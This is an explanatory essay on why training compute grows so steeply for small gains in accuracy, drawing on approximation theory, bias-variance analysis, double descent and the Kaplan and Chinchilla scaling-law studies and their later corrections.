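Halving the root-mean-square error means quartering the squared error, which takes four times as many units under this bound. The factor is four whether the function has 2 inputs or 20.

Barron's proof works like an opinion poll. He wrote the target as an average over an infinite population of units, then drew n of them at random. The squared error of such a sample falls as 1/n, however varied the population. This works because a network can fit each unit's direction and position to the target. Barron also showed that if the n building blocks are fixed in advance and only their weights can change, the worst squared error over the same class can't fall faster than n^(−2/d). With d = 20 inputs, halving the root-mean-square error at that rate would take about a million times as many terms.

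The number of units needed can still depend heavily on dimension, however, because C_f comes from an integral over all d dimensions and is often exponentially large in d. If C_f doubled with each added input, adding 20 inputs would multiply the number of units needed for the same error by 4²⁰, or about a trillion. The usual smoothness conditions can guarantee that C_f is finite but not that it is small, and even these conditions can be strict. With 20 inputs, one sufficient condition that Barron gives requires square-integrable derivatives up to order 12.

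Barron also lists many functions for which C_f grows only in proportion to d or its square root, and shows that scaling, adding and composing functions in the class can produce other functions in the class. Scientists and engineers often build functions in these ways, so Barron considered the class plausible for practical problems. Nobody can compute C_f for the function that gives the probability of the next word, so the theorem shows that a relatively small network can be accurate for some functions, but not that this holds for language modeling.

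### The effective dimension of data

A small color photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If recognizing its contents meant approximating a generic function with 3,072 inputs and two derivatives, halving the error would multiply the number of parameters by 2¹⁵³⁶, a number with 463 digits. Networks learn to classify such images well, so the function can't be generic. One explanation is that real images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. They may lie near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, just as the Earth's surface is two-dimensional but sits in three-dimensional space.

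Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, applied the cell argument to this surface. ReLU networks compute functions made of linear pieces, so the gap within a cell of side h is about h². Mean squared error is the square of the gap and falls as h⁴. The excess loss of a language model behaves in the same way when the gap is small. Since the number of cells grows as h^(−d),

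excess loss ∝ N^(−α), with α ≈ 4/d

where d is now the intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the manifold. This is the classical rate for s = 2, squared because the loss measures squared gaps. Halving the excess loss multiplies the parameters by 2^(d/4), which is 32 for d = 20. For targets with extra structure, Sharma and Kaplan expected α to exceed 4/d and the price to be lower.

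To test the formula, d has to be measured without relying on α. Sharma and Kaplan recorded the activity of a trained network's last hidden layer for thousands of inputs, treated each input's activity as a point, and compared the distances from each point to its nearest neighbors. The second-nearest neighbor is often much farther away than the nearest in a low-dimensional space, but usually only slightly farther in a high-dimensional one, so the typical ratio of the two distances can be used to estimate the dimension.

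The formula was very accurate in artificial tasks. Sharma and Kaplan built "teacher" networks with random weights and between 2 and 19 inputs, then trained "student" networks of various sizes to copy them, with unlimited data. The measured dimension was almost exactly 4/α. They also tried a teacher that added a function of three inputs to a separate function of six. The measured dimension was roughly the sum of the two parts' dimensions, but the exponent matched the six-input part alone, apparently because students could learn the parts separately. The growth in network size needed to improve accuracy can therefore depend on the structure of the target as well as on the dimension of the data.

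Results on real data were mixed. Small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, matched the formula well, but trends on three other image datasets were less clear. For language, Kaplan and colleagues had measured an exponent of about 0.076, which implies a dimension of 53. Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of more than 90 in a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. This fits the prediction that α is at least 4/d, but it makes 4/d a poor estimate of α. A dimension of 90 would give an exponent of 0.044, and halving the loss would then take about 6 million times as many parameters, compared with about 9,000 times at the measured exponent.

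The measurement of d is also doubtful for language. The method is fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions but usually underestimates higher ones. When Sharma and Kaplan used 1,024 tokens from a single passage instead of tokens from different texts, they got a dimension of about 7. They concluded that a single number may not describe the language manifold well.

The theory offers a reason why scaling trends for language continue for so long. If d is 53, a 100,000-fold increase in parameters shrinks the side of each cell by only about a fifth. Models across that range divide the data at nearly the same resolution, so it isn't surprising that one formula fits them all.

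### When data or parameters run short

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues extended the manifold theory to dataset size in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021). With D training examples, the typical distance from a new example to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d). If the network interpolates smoothly between training examples, the loss falls as D^(−4/d), by the same reasoning as before. They call this resolution-limited scaling. It applies when either data or parameters are scarce and the other is effectively unlimited.

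Increasing the plentiful resource has a different effect, called variance-limited scaling. It brings the loss closer to a floor set by the scarce resource but does not lower that floor. The gap above the floor shrinks in proportion to 1/D if data are plentiful, or to 1/width if parameters are. An infinitely large dataset or network would give a definite limiting loss, and the variance of random fluctuations around that limit shrinks at these rates. Since the number of parameters in a deep network grows roughly as the square of the width, halving the gap takes twice the data or about four times the parameters, whatever the dimension.

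Bahri and colleagues confirmed the variance-limited rates across several datasets, network designs and loss functions. These experiments were tiny, with models of around 1,000 parameters or training sets of around 100 examples. Using teacher and student networks, they also confirmed the 4/d rate for both data and parameters. On standard image datasets, however, the relation between the exponent and the measured dimension was "less clear".

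Two further experiments with images support the broader idea that the exponent depends on the inputs. Merging the categories of CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 categories, into broader ones did not visibly change the data exponent, but adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images changed it considerably. This fits the idea that most of the difficulty is in resolving the inputs, whatever their labels.

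*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024), a later analysis of linear models, questions the division into regimes. It argues that the two types of scaling always occur together, with a resolution-limited exponent for the bottleneck resource and variance-limited exponents for the others. This mostly corrects how people describe the theory, since the rates stay the same. It also means that a measured exponent is hard to interpret without knowing which resource was the bottleneck.

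*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) applies the theory to a family of chemistry models called MIST and reports exponents of about 1 for parameters and 0.54 for data. It takes the first as a sign of variance-limited scaling and the second as evidence that data are the bottleneck, with a manifold of at least 4/0.54, or about 7.4, dimensions. These results confirm the theory only weakly, because the dimension is calculated from the theory's formula and not measured separately. The parameter exponent also fits a linear model better than a deep network, where a rate of 1/width corresponds to an exponent of about one half in the number of parameters.

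There are other explanations of the exponent besides the manifold account. Bahri and colleagues themselves showed that in linear models the exponent follows from how quickly the importance of successive features declines, and a manifold is only one possible cause of that decline. The review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists at least three distinct explanations of resolution-limited scaling and describes the causes as poorly understood. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) adds that it is unclear how the theoretical models apply to large language models. The case that small gains in accuracy on language require large increases in compute therefore depends much more on the measured exponents than on any explanation of them.

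### From model size to training compute

For broad classes of functions, the network size needed in the worst case grows at least as a power of 1/e, so each halving of the error multiplies the required size by some constant factor. That factor is about four under Barron's bound and can reach thousands or millions when the effective dimension is high. For some functions, such as x², the required size grows more slowly, but the measured exponent for language doesn't suggest that next-word prediction is one of them.

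Converting the number of parameters into training compute takes further assumptions. DeVore's survey of nonlinear approximation observes that the number of parameters usually correlates well with computational effort, which is reasonable for the effort of evaluating a function once. Training compute, however, is roughly 6ND, and the theorems about N don't determine D. If D stays fixed, compute grows in proportion to N. If a larger model needs proportionally more data to control estimation error, compute grows as N², and the thousandfold increase in parameters in the example with 20 inputs becomes a millionfold increase in compute. A minimum model size also doesn't set a minimum compute per token, because the lower bounds count every weight and mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights at each step.

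Even if an accurate network exists, training may not find it with a reasonable amount of compute. Barron warned that the theorem avoids the curse of dimensionality for accuracy "but not in terms of computational complexity", because no known algorithm was guaranteed to find good weights in a reasonable time. Sharma and Kaplan did not explain how loss scales with compute, because that depends on optimization. Five years later, *Beyond Scaling Curves* still described the role of learning dynamics as opaque.

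The theorems also don't determine how fast error falls over time. If the error halved every year, model size would grow exponentially, because each halving multiplies the size by a constant factor. With the exponent of 0.076, for example, fivefold annual growth in parameters would lower the loss by only about 11.5 percent a year. The formula holds whether or not developers added the parameters to get that improvement.

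## How bias and variance push models and datasets to grow

Approximation theory assumes unlimited data, but real models learn from a finite sample. A model flexible enough to fit a complicated target can also fit random variation in its sample. Statisticians study this problem by splitting a model's expected error into noise, bias and variance.

### Splitting the squared error

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, derived the split for squared error and applied it to neural networks. The derivation takes a single input x and uses four quantities:

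- y is a new outcome at x, which can vary from one observation to the next.
- g is the average outcome at x, and so the best possible prediction.
- f is the prediction of a model trained on one random sample.
- f̄ is the average of f over all samples of the same size.

The error is the sum of three gaps:

y − f = (y − g) + (g − f̄) + (f̄ − f)

Squaring the right-hand side produces three squares and three cross products. The cross products average to zero, because y − g averages to zero whatever the sample was, f̄ − f averages to zero over samples, and g − f̄ is a constant. This leaves

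E[(y − f)²] = E[(y − g)²] + (g − f̄)² + E[(f − f̄)²]

or, in words, expected squared error = noise + squared bias + variance. The formula holds for every learning method, and nothing in it forces variance to rise when bias falls. Whether the two trade off depends on the method.

Bias and variance clearly trade off in nearest-neighbor averaging, which predicts the outcome at x by averaging the outcomes of the k training examples closest to x. If each outcome has independent noise with variance σ², the average has variance σ²/k, so more neighbors mean less variance. But the extra neighbors are farther from x, where the target may be different, which adds bias.

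For example, suppose the target is one full cycle of a sine wave with a height of 1, and there are 100 evenly spaced training examples whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. At the peak of the wave, the errors (leaving out the noise in the new outcome) are:

| Neighbors (k) | Squared bias | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 |
| 5 | 0.00002 | 0.0080 | 0.0080 |
| 13 | 0.0008 | 0.0031 | 0.0038 |
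| 21 | 0.0050 | 0.0019 | 0.0069 |
| 41 | 0.0647 | 0.0010 | 0.0657 |

The best choice is 13 neighbors. With 41, the average includes so much of the wave's slopes that it falls well short of the peak.

Geman and colleagues measured the same pattern in a classification problem. They drew a wavy boundary across a rectangle, generated 100 training sets of 100 labeled points each, and compared the resulting predictions. Using two or three nearest neighbors worked best when the boundary determined every label. When labels near the boundary were partly random, eight or nine worked best, because there was more noise to average away. Likewise, a neural network with 15 hidden units did best on the labels without noise, and one with a single hidden unit did best on the noisy labels.

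They concluded that flexible models needed prohibitively large training sets to keep variance down, and that "parallel architectures and fast hardware do not help here" because the shortage was of training examples. They advised building the right assumptions into the model by hand.

### How much data a given accuracy takes

The cell argument from approximation theory also gives a price in data. For a target with d inputs and s bounded derivatives, cells of side h give a squared bias of about h^(2s). With n training examples, each cell contains about n × h^d of them, so the variance is about 1/(n × h^d). Smaller cells reduce the bias and raise the variance, and the total is lowest when the two are about equal. That happens at h = n^(−1/(2s+d)), where

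squared error ∝ n^(−2s/(2s+d))

Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, proved that some method achieves this rate for every function in the class and that no method can guarantee a faster one.

With s = 2 and d = 20, the exponent is −4/24, or −1/6, so halving the squared error takes 2⁶ = 64 times as much data. The number of cells, and therefore of parameters, has to grow 32-fold at the same time. If training compute is proportional to parameters times data, as in the 6ND rule, it grows about 2,000-fold:

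| Inputs (s = 2) | Data | Parameters | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 times | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 20 | 64 times | 32 times | 2,048 times |
| 100 | 67 million times | 34 million times | About 2 × 10¹⁵ times |

Halving the squared error lowers the error itself by only about 29 percent, which is why the parameters grow 32-fold here and not 1,024-fold.

Stone's earlier paper, *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*, sets out the main conditions, which are that the outcomes are noisy and the inputs are spread over all d dimensions. Photographs and text probably don't meet the second condition, since they seem to occupy a much smaller part of the space of possible inputs. The rate also describes the hardest functions in the class. The figures in the table therefore illustrate the mechanism but are not estimates for any real model.

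To lower the error, a developer needs a larger model to reduce the bias and more data to hold the variance down, and both require more compute. Adding data without enlarging the model would leave the bias in place, and a larger model trained on the same data could have a higher total error.

In this picture, developers seeking accuracy increase training compute only as far as their data allows. A developer with a fixed dataset should stop enlarging the model once the increase in variance outweighs the reduction in bias.

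### When computing time is the limit

Bottou recalled in an interview with Facebook (2018) that in the 2000s the volume of data was growing much faster than the computing power available to process it. Bottou and Bousquet's framework covers the case where computing power is scarcer than data because it includes optimization error.

When computing time is the limit, the developer chooses how many training examples to use. The developer can use a larger model, process more examples or fit the same examples more exactly, but each leaves less time for the other two. Model size therefore involves a trade-off even with unlimited data, because a larger model processes fewer examples in the same time. Unlike in the data-limited case, more computing time always helps, since the developer can use it to reduce whichever error is largest.

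Bottou and Bousquet used this framework to compare training algorithms. Ordinary gradient descent goes through the whole training set before adjusting the parameters, while stochastic gradient descent adjusts them after every example. The stochastic method is much worse at finding the exact best fit to the training data, but it learns better when computing time is limited. The time it needs to bring the excess error down to ε grows only as 1/ε, so halving the error takes twice the time. For ordinary gradient descent, halving the error takes somewhat more than twice the time if estimation error falls quickly as data grow, and more than four times if it falls slowly.

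*Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) reached a similar result for a developer with unlimited examples and a fixed time budget. The best error that stochastic gradient descent can guarantee is inversely proportional to the budget, and the right strategy is to use as many new examples as possible.

Doubling compute for each halving of error is a small increase compared with the 2,048-fold increase in the table. The two differ because both analyses keep the family of functions fixed and measure only the distance to its best member. Under those assumptions, the steep growth in compute comes from enlarging the family. However, Bottou and Bousquet's proof relies on strong assumptions that neural networks don't meet: the model is linear in its parameters, and the loss has a single minimum.

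### Double descent

If the amount of data is fixed, the textbook trade-off predicts that error on new data falls and then rises as the model grows. Neural networks often did not follow this U-shaped curve. Practitioners trained networks large enough to fit every training example exactly, and these networks still predicted new examples well.

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, proposed that the U is only the first part of a longer curve. The error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can just fit all its training examples, and then falls a second time. This pattern is called double descent.

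Their clearest example used 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The model was a two-layer network whose first layer had random, fixed weights, so training set only the second. The error followed the usual U until the number of random features approached 10,000, the number of images, where the model was useless as a classifier. With more features, the error fell below the bottom of the U, and it was lowest in the limit of infinitely many features.

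Belkin and colleagues attributed the second descent to smoothness. At the threshold, essentially only one solution fits the data exactly, and it is usually erratic. A larger model can fit the data in many ways, and the training method they used picks the solution with the smallest weights, which tends to be smooth. They illustrated this by fitting models to 10 points on a line. The overall size of the weights, corrected for the number of features, was about 695 with 40 random features and about 159 with 4,000.

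They also tested a network that trained both of its layers on 4,000 MNIST images. They placed the threshold at 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units, because each image counts once for each of the ten digits. The error fell beyond that threshold. But according to *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026), the second descent begins exactly where the method for setting the initial weights changed, so it may be an artifact of that change. The same paper does find double descent in models with fixed features, including the random-feature model, and in random forests, which average many decision trees.

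Nakkiran and colleagues (2019) studied deeper networks. As *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (2021) explains, they defined the effective complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no error. They expected extra complexity to help when this number is well below or well above the size of the training set, and to hurt when the two are close. Longer training also raises effective complexity, so test error can fall, rise and fall again within a single run. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes one such experiment, which trained ResNet18 image classifiers for up to 4,000 passes over CIFAR-10 with deliberately wrong labels on 15 percent of the images.

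More data can hurt in the critical region. A medium-sized model trained for a fixed, large number of passes sometimes does better with fewer examples, although *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) notes that the effect disappears when training stops early.

Some researchers think the textbook curve still holds if complexity is measured by something other than the number of parameters. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) argues that standard experiments increase two kinds of complexity one after the other, and that the double-descent shape comes from plotting both on one axis. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) measured how many parameters a network effectively uses when it predicts new examples, and found that bigger networks do not necessarily learn more complex functions. Their view seems the most sensible, but it makes little difference to how much compute training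 takes, because that depends on the actual number of parameters, including those that add nothing to effective complexity.

### Measured variance in wide networks

Belkin and colleagues measured only total error, so they couldn't tell whether variance had stopped rising. In *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018), Neal, Mittal and colleagues measured bias and variance separately. At each width, they trained 50 networks with one hidden layer, each on a different random resample of the training set, and compared the predictions. As width increased, bias and variance both fell on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (a set of photographed house numbers), and even on a training set of 100 digits.

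To find out why, they trained another 100 networks per width, using 10 random seeds for the training sample and 10 for the training process, which begins from random weights. The variance due to the sample rose slowly with width, then leveled off. The variance due to the training process fell enough to bring the total down.

Neal and colleagues also questioned the original evidence for a trade-off in neural networks. In 1992, Geman and colleagues trained networks with up to 24 hidden units on sets of 200 noisy digits and reported that variance rose with size. But their plot shows variance dipping at the largest sizes, which they attributed to incomplete training. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) accepts the trade-off for the other methods in the 1992 paper, which are nearest neighbors, kernel regression and splines.

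*Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) reconciles most of these results. In its measurements on image datasets, bias falls steadily as networks get wider, while variance rises and then falls. The total error therefore falls steadily if bias is much larger than variance, rises and then falls if variance dominates, and shows double descent in intermediate cases. Geman's small networks may have been on the rising side of the variance curve, and most of Neal's on the falling side.

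These findings removed a reason to keep models small. Under the textbook trade-off, a larger model trained on a fixed dataset risked being less accurate. The experiments suggest that this risk is usually small well past the threshold, so a developer with spare compute can try a larger model. But the measured trend applies to width, and Neal and colleagues found a different trend in variance when they made networks deeper. On the smallest training set, they also had to tune the step size for each width. The variance due to the sample leveled off instead of vanishing, so even very wide networks benefit from more data.

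Double descent is a poor explanation for the growth of compute. Training compute had already been doubling about every six months for eight years when Belkin and colleagues published the theory. Large language models have also mostly stayed below the threshold at which a model has enough parameters to fit its training data exactly. Belkin and colleagues estimated that reaching this threshold on ImageNet, a set of about a million labeled photographs, might take a billion parameters, more than many image models had, and they considered the classical picture more appropriate in that setting. Their estimate multiplies the number of training examples by the number of possible answers. For a language model, that would mean tens of thousands of parameters per training token, and GPT-3 had less than one. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) observes that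 double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models.

### Spending compute when data run short

Bottou's situation in the 2000s has since reversed. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by 3 percent a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. They tested how far extra compute can make up for missing data, using a fixed set of 200 million tokens of web text.

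With standard settings, training a larger model and going over the data more times soon stopped lowering the loss on new text. Too many passes raised it, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss was about 3.75.

Stronger regularization fixed the problem. Kim and colleagues used weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero during training. The usual strength is 0.1, but their best settings ranged from 0.8 for the smallest model to 3.2 for the largest. Larger models then did better at every size they tried, and the losses followed

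loss = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. This agrees with theoretical work on regression in which the right amount of regularization removes the peak of double descent. Each doubling of the model roughly halves the gap to 3.43, but no model of any size gets below that floor.

Kim and colleagues got below the 3.43 floor with an ensemble, averaging the predictions of three separately trained models of 300 million parameters each. The models started from different random weights and saw the data in a different order, so averaging should cancel much of the variance that Neal and colleagues attributed to the training process. Extrapolating to infinitely many models of infinite size gave a loss of 3.17.

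By their estimate, the standard approach would need 5.17 times as much data to reach 3.17. That figure depends on several layers of extrapolation, but the best ensemble they actually trained, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters, did as well as the standard approach does with 3.75 times as much data. The advantage stayed about the same in tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens.

So compute can replace data, but only up to a limit. Their fits put the irreducible loss at roughly 1.9, so going from 3.75 to 3.17 removes a little under a third of the excess loss. Even unlimited compute, used in these ways, helped only about as much as a fivefold increase in data. Better methods may raise that limit, and the experiments were tiny by current standards, with a main dataset 1,500 times smaller than GPT-3's.

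When data are scarce, more training compute can improve accuracy without increasing the size of the model that users run. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained one new model of the same size on a mixture of the generated and original text. Training the ensemble took at least eight times the compute of training one member. The new model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model trained in the ordinary way, so it kept most of the ensemble's improvement.

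They also tried the approach on a larger model, Llama 3.2 3B, which they trained further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models using 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics benchmarks, slightly above the 39.2 percent of a single model that used the full 73 billion tokens. Part of the gain came from reducing the batch size, the amount of text processed between adjustments to the model, which raised the 4-billion-token score from 30.6 to 34.5 percent before any ensembling or repetition.

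Repeating data is less attractive when a developer can get more text of lower quality. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) cites evidence that dozens of passes over a heavily filtered dataset work worse than training on a larger, less selective one. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' results, because their best single models made only 8 to 16 passes and they had ruled out adding text. Patel and Han point out that heavy filtering is a particular problem for frontier models, because developers keep these models cheap to run by training them on up to 100 times more text than would be compute-optimal for their size.

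## What controlled scaling experiments found

Approximation theory and bias-variance theory both lead to power laws, in which error falls as model size or data grows, but neither predicts the exponent for real text or images. Researchers therefore measure it by training many models that differ only in size, data or training time and fitting a formula, called a scaling law, to the results. Holding the method fixed isolates the effect of compute, which can't be isolated in the historical record because methods and budgets changed together.

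### Learning curves in four domains

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, ran what was then the largest study of this kind, using about 50 years of GPU time at the Chinese company Baidu. From each dataset they took a series of samples, each roughly twice the size of the last, with the largest 100 to 1,000 times the size of the smallest. For each sample, they searched for the model size that gave the lowest error on a fixed set of held-out examples.

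In all four domains, error fell along a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes. It was therefore proportional to D^(−β), where D is the amount of data. The exponent β varied widely:

| Task | Error measure | β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Right label not among the top five guesses | 0.488 | 4 times |
| Image classification | Top guess wrong | 0.309 | 9 times |
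| Speech recognition | Characters wrong | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation | Tokens wrong | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Predicting characters | Loss | 0.094 | About 1,600 times |
| Predicting words | Loss | 0.066 | About 39,000 times |

Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, at which halving the error takes four times or twice as much data, respectively. Only the most lenient image measure had an exponent close to either value.

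The straight line holds only over a middle range of dataset sizes. The image classifiers did no better than guessing with fewer than about 25 images per category. Error should level off once there is enough data, at a floor set by noise and mislabeled examples, though it did not reach that floor on any of the real tasks.

Better designs lowered the curves without making them steeper. Two very different networks for predicting words had almost the same exponent, and changing the training algorithm lowered the character models' loss by about 5 percent but hardly altered the slope. If that holds generally, a better method reduces the resources needed for every level of accuracy by the same factor, but each further halving of error still multiplies those resources by as much as the last one did.

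For images, the best model size grew in proportion to D^0.57, where D is the amount of training data. If compute is proportional to model size times data, halving the share of images for which the model's top guess was wrong took about 34 times as much compute. For word prediction, where the best model size grew as D^0.69, the same calculation gives 57 million times as much. That figure is hard to take literally, because the fitted formula leaves out the irreducible loss, which no model can eliminate.

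### The first compute law for language models

Kaplan and colleagues focused on language and the Transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and most later language models. Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the embedding, a lookup table that converts tokens into lists of numbers. The training sets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. When only one resource was limited, the loss fell as a power of that resource, with exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute.

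At a fixed number of parameters, varying the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected the loss. The gains also carried over to kinds of text the models had not trained on, such as books and Wikipedia. The loss on these was higher by a roughly constant amount but fell at nearly the same rate.

With an exponent of 0.050, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. The formula also lets the loss fall toward zero as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss had to flatten out eventually but saw no sign of it in their data.

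"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) also estimated how to divide a growing compute budget between model size and data. The best model size grew as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. Developers followed this advice, and most of the very large models of the next two years were trained on about 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 had been, even when they had far more parameters.

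### Three estimates from DeepMind

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that those models were much too large for their budgets. The team, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best division of compute in three ways:

- They trained each model size for four different lengths of time and recorded which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The best model size grew as C^0.50.
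- They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and varied the model size within each. Loss plotted against size formed a valley, and the size at the bottom grew as C^0.49.
- They fitted one formula to all the final losses, which gave C^0.46.

The formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss. The term A/N^α is approximation error, and B/D^β combines estimation error with optimization error. The published fit was E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

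All three estimates imply that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues used the compute budget of DeepMind's Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on over four times as much text. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on the large majority of tasks. This is a single comparison, but the researchers had predicted the result from runs that used less than a hundredth of the compute.

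### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their results and those of Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every model, so short runs ended before the rate had fallen much, and their losses came out too high.

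Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation with over 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They first reproduced the older result, then corrected one feature of the setup at a time. The reproduction on one web dataset gave an exponent of 0.84 for the best model size, compared with Kaplan's 0.88 before a correction for batch size.

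| Setup | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan's setup | 0.84 |
| Counting the arithmetic in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorter warmup for smaller models | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Training settings tuned for each size, with no decay | 0.50 |

The last layer converts the network's output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Omitting this layer from the count understates compute by about 10 percent for the larger models and about 90 percent for the smallest. During warmup, at the start of training, the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan's warmup lasted equally long for every model, so the small models needed extra data to complete it. Matching the learning rate decay to each run changed the exponent by only 0.03, although Hoffmann and colleagues had offered this as the explanation for the discrepancy with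 Kaplan's results.

Pearce and Song (*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, 2024) reached a similar diagnosis almost entirely by calculation. They generated artificial loss curves from Hoffmann's formula, limited them to the model sizes Kaplan used and left out the embedding parameters. The best model size then appeared to grow as C^0.74 to C^0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. The embedding makes up about half of a network with 20 million parameters but a negligible part of a very large one, so leaving it out bends the curve at small sizes.

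### A replication and a corrected fit

Two of Hoffmann's three methods agreed closely, but the third, a fitted formula, didn't quite match them. At Chinchilla's scale, the formula gave an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla was trained on 20.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced the mismatch to the fitting. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 data points from a published chart by converting the color of each dot back into a loss. Their fit to these points was

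L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

with a standard error of 0.02 on each exponent. It implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods.

The original fit was wrong for two reasons. The software averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, and the smaller result made the search stop too early. The paper also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which by itself inflates the data term by about 13 percent for a typical dataset. The early stopping, which Hoffmann's team confirmed, also explains their implausibly narrow confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of the best model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that justifying this interval would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

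The correction changes the exponents and also lowers the estimated room for improvement. For a compute budget the size of GPT-3's, the best split between parameters and data leaves an excess loss of 0.25 under the original fit and 0.18 under the corrected fit.

### The compute price of lower loss

The formula for the loss leads to a price once compute is limited to C = 6ND. With a fixed budget, 1 percent more parameters means 1 percent less data. The best split is the point where the gain from one exactly offsets the loss from the other:

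α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The two error terms therefore stay in a fixed ratio as the budget grows, and halving the excess loss means halving both. Halving the first takes 2^(1/α) times as many parameters, and halving the second takes 2^(1/β) times as much data. Compute is proportional to the product of the two, so it has to grow by a factor of

2^(1/α + 1/β)

Put another way, the lowest achievable excess loss is proportional to C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β). The different fits give these prices for one halving:

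| Fit | γ | Parameters | Data | Compute | Years at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann, as published | 0.154 | 7.7 times | 11.9 times | 91 times | 2.8 |
| Hoffmann, unrounded | 0.155 | 7.7 times | 11.4 times | 88 times | 2.8 |
| Besiroglu | 0.178 | 7.3 times | 6.7 times | 49 times | 2.4 |

Moving both of Besiroglu's exponents up or down by one standard error changes the last price to 40 or 62 times.

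These increases in compute are far smaller than Kaplan's factor of a million, but they halve only the excess loss, while Kaplan's halves the total. Under Besiroglu's fit, no amount of compute could halve the total loss of a model like GPT-3, because over 90 percent of that loss is irreducible. The two studies are compatible where their data overlap. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the total loss in Besiroglu's formula falls with an exponent of about 0.05, the same as Kaplan's. At GPT-3's training compute, the exponent falls to 0.016.

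Here is what repeated halvings would look like, starting from GPT-3's budget of 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP and using Besiroglu's fit:

| Compute | Excess loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's budget | 0.175 | 1.992 |
| 49 times | 0.088 | 1.905 |
| 2,400 times | 0.044 | 1.861 |
| 116,000 times | 0.022 | 1.839 |

Each row takes 49 times the compute of the row above and lowers the loss by half as much as the row above did.

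Dividing the budget badly between parameters and tokens raises the compute needed by much less than this. For GPT-3's budget, the fit gives an optimum of about 53 billion parameters and 990 billion tokens, whereas GPT-3 used 175 billion and 300 billion. Yet by the same formula, the best split would have reached GPT-3's loss with about 61 percent of the compute, a difference that fivefold annual growth covers in less than four months. This estimate is rough because GPT-3 was trained on different text. The disagreement between Kaplan and Hoffmann mattered for choosing a model size, but it does little to explain why compute grew exponentially.

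Under a power law, compute has to grow exponentially to cut the excess loss by the same percentage every year, just as model size did in approximation theory. Increasing compute fivefold each year cuts the excess loss by about 25 percent a year. If a developer instead added the same amount of compute each year, it would take ten years to reach ten times the first year's compute and cut the excess loss by a third, and then another ninety years to cut the remainder by a third.

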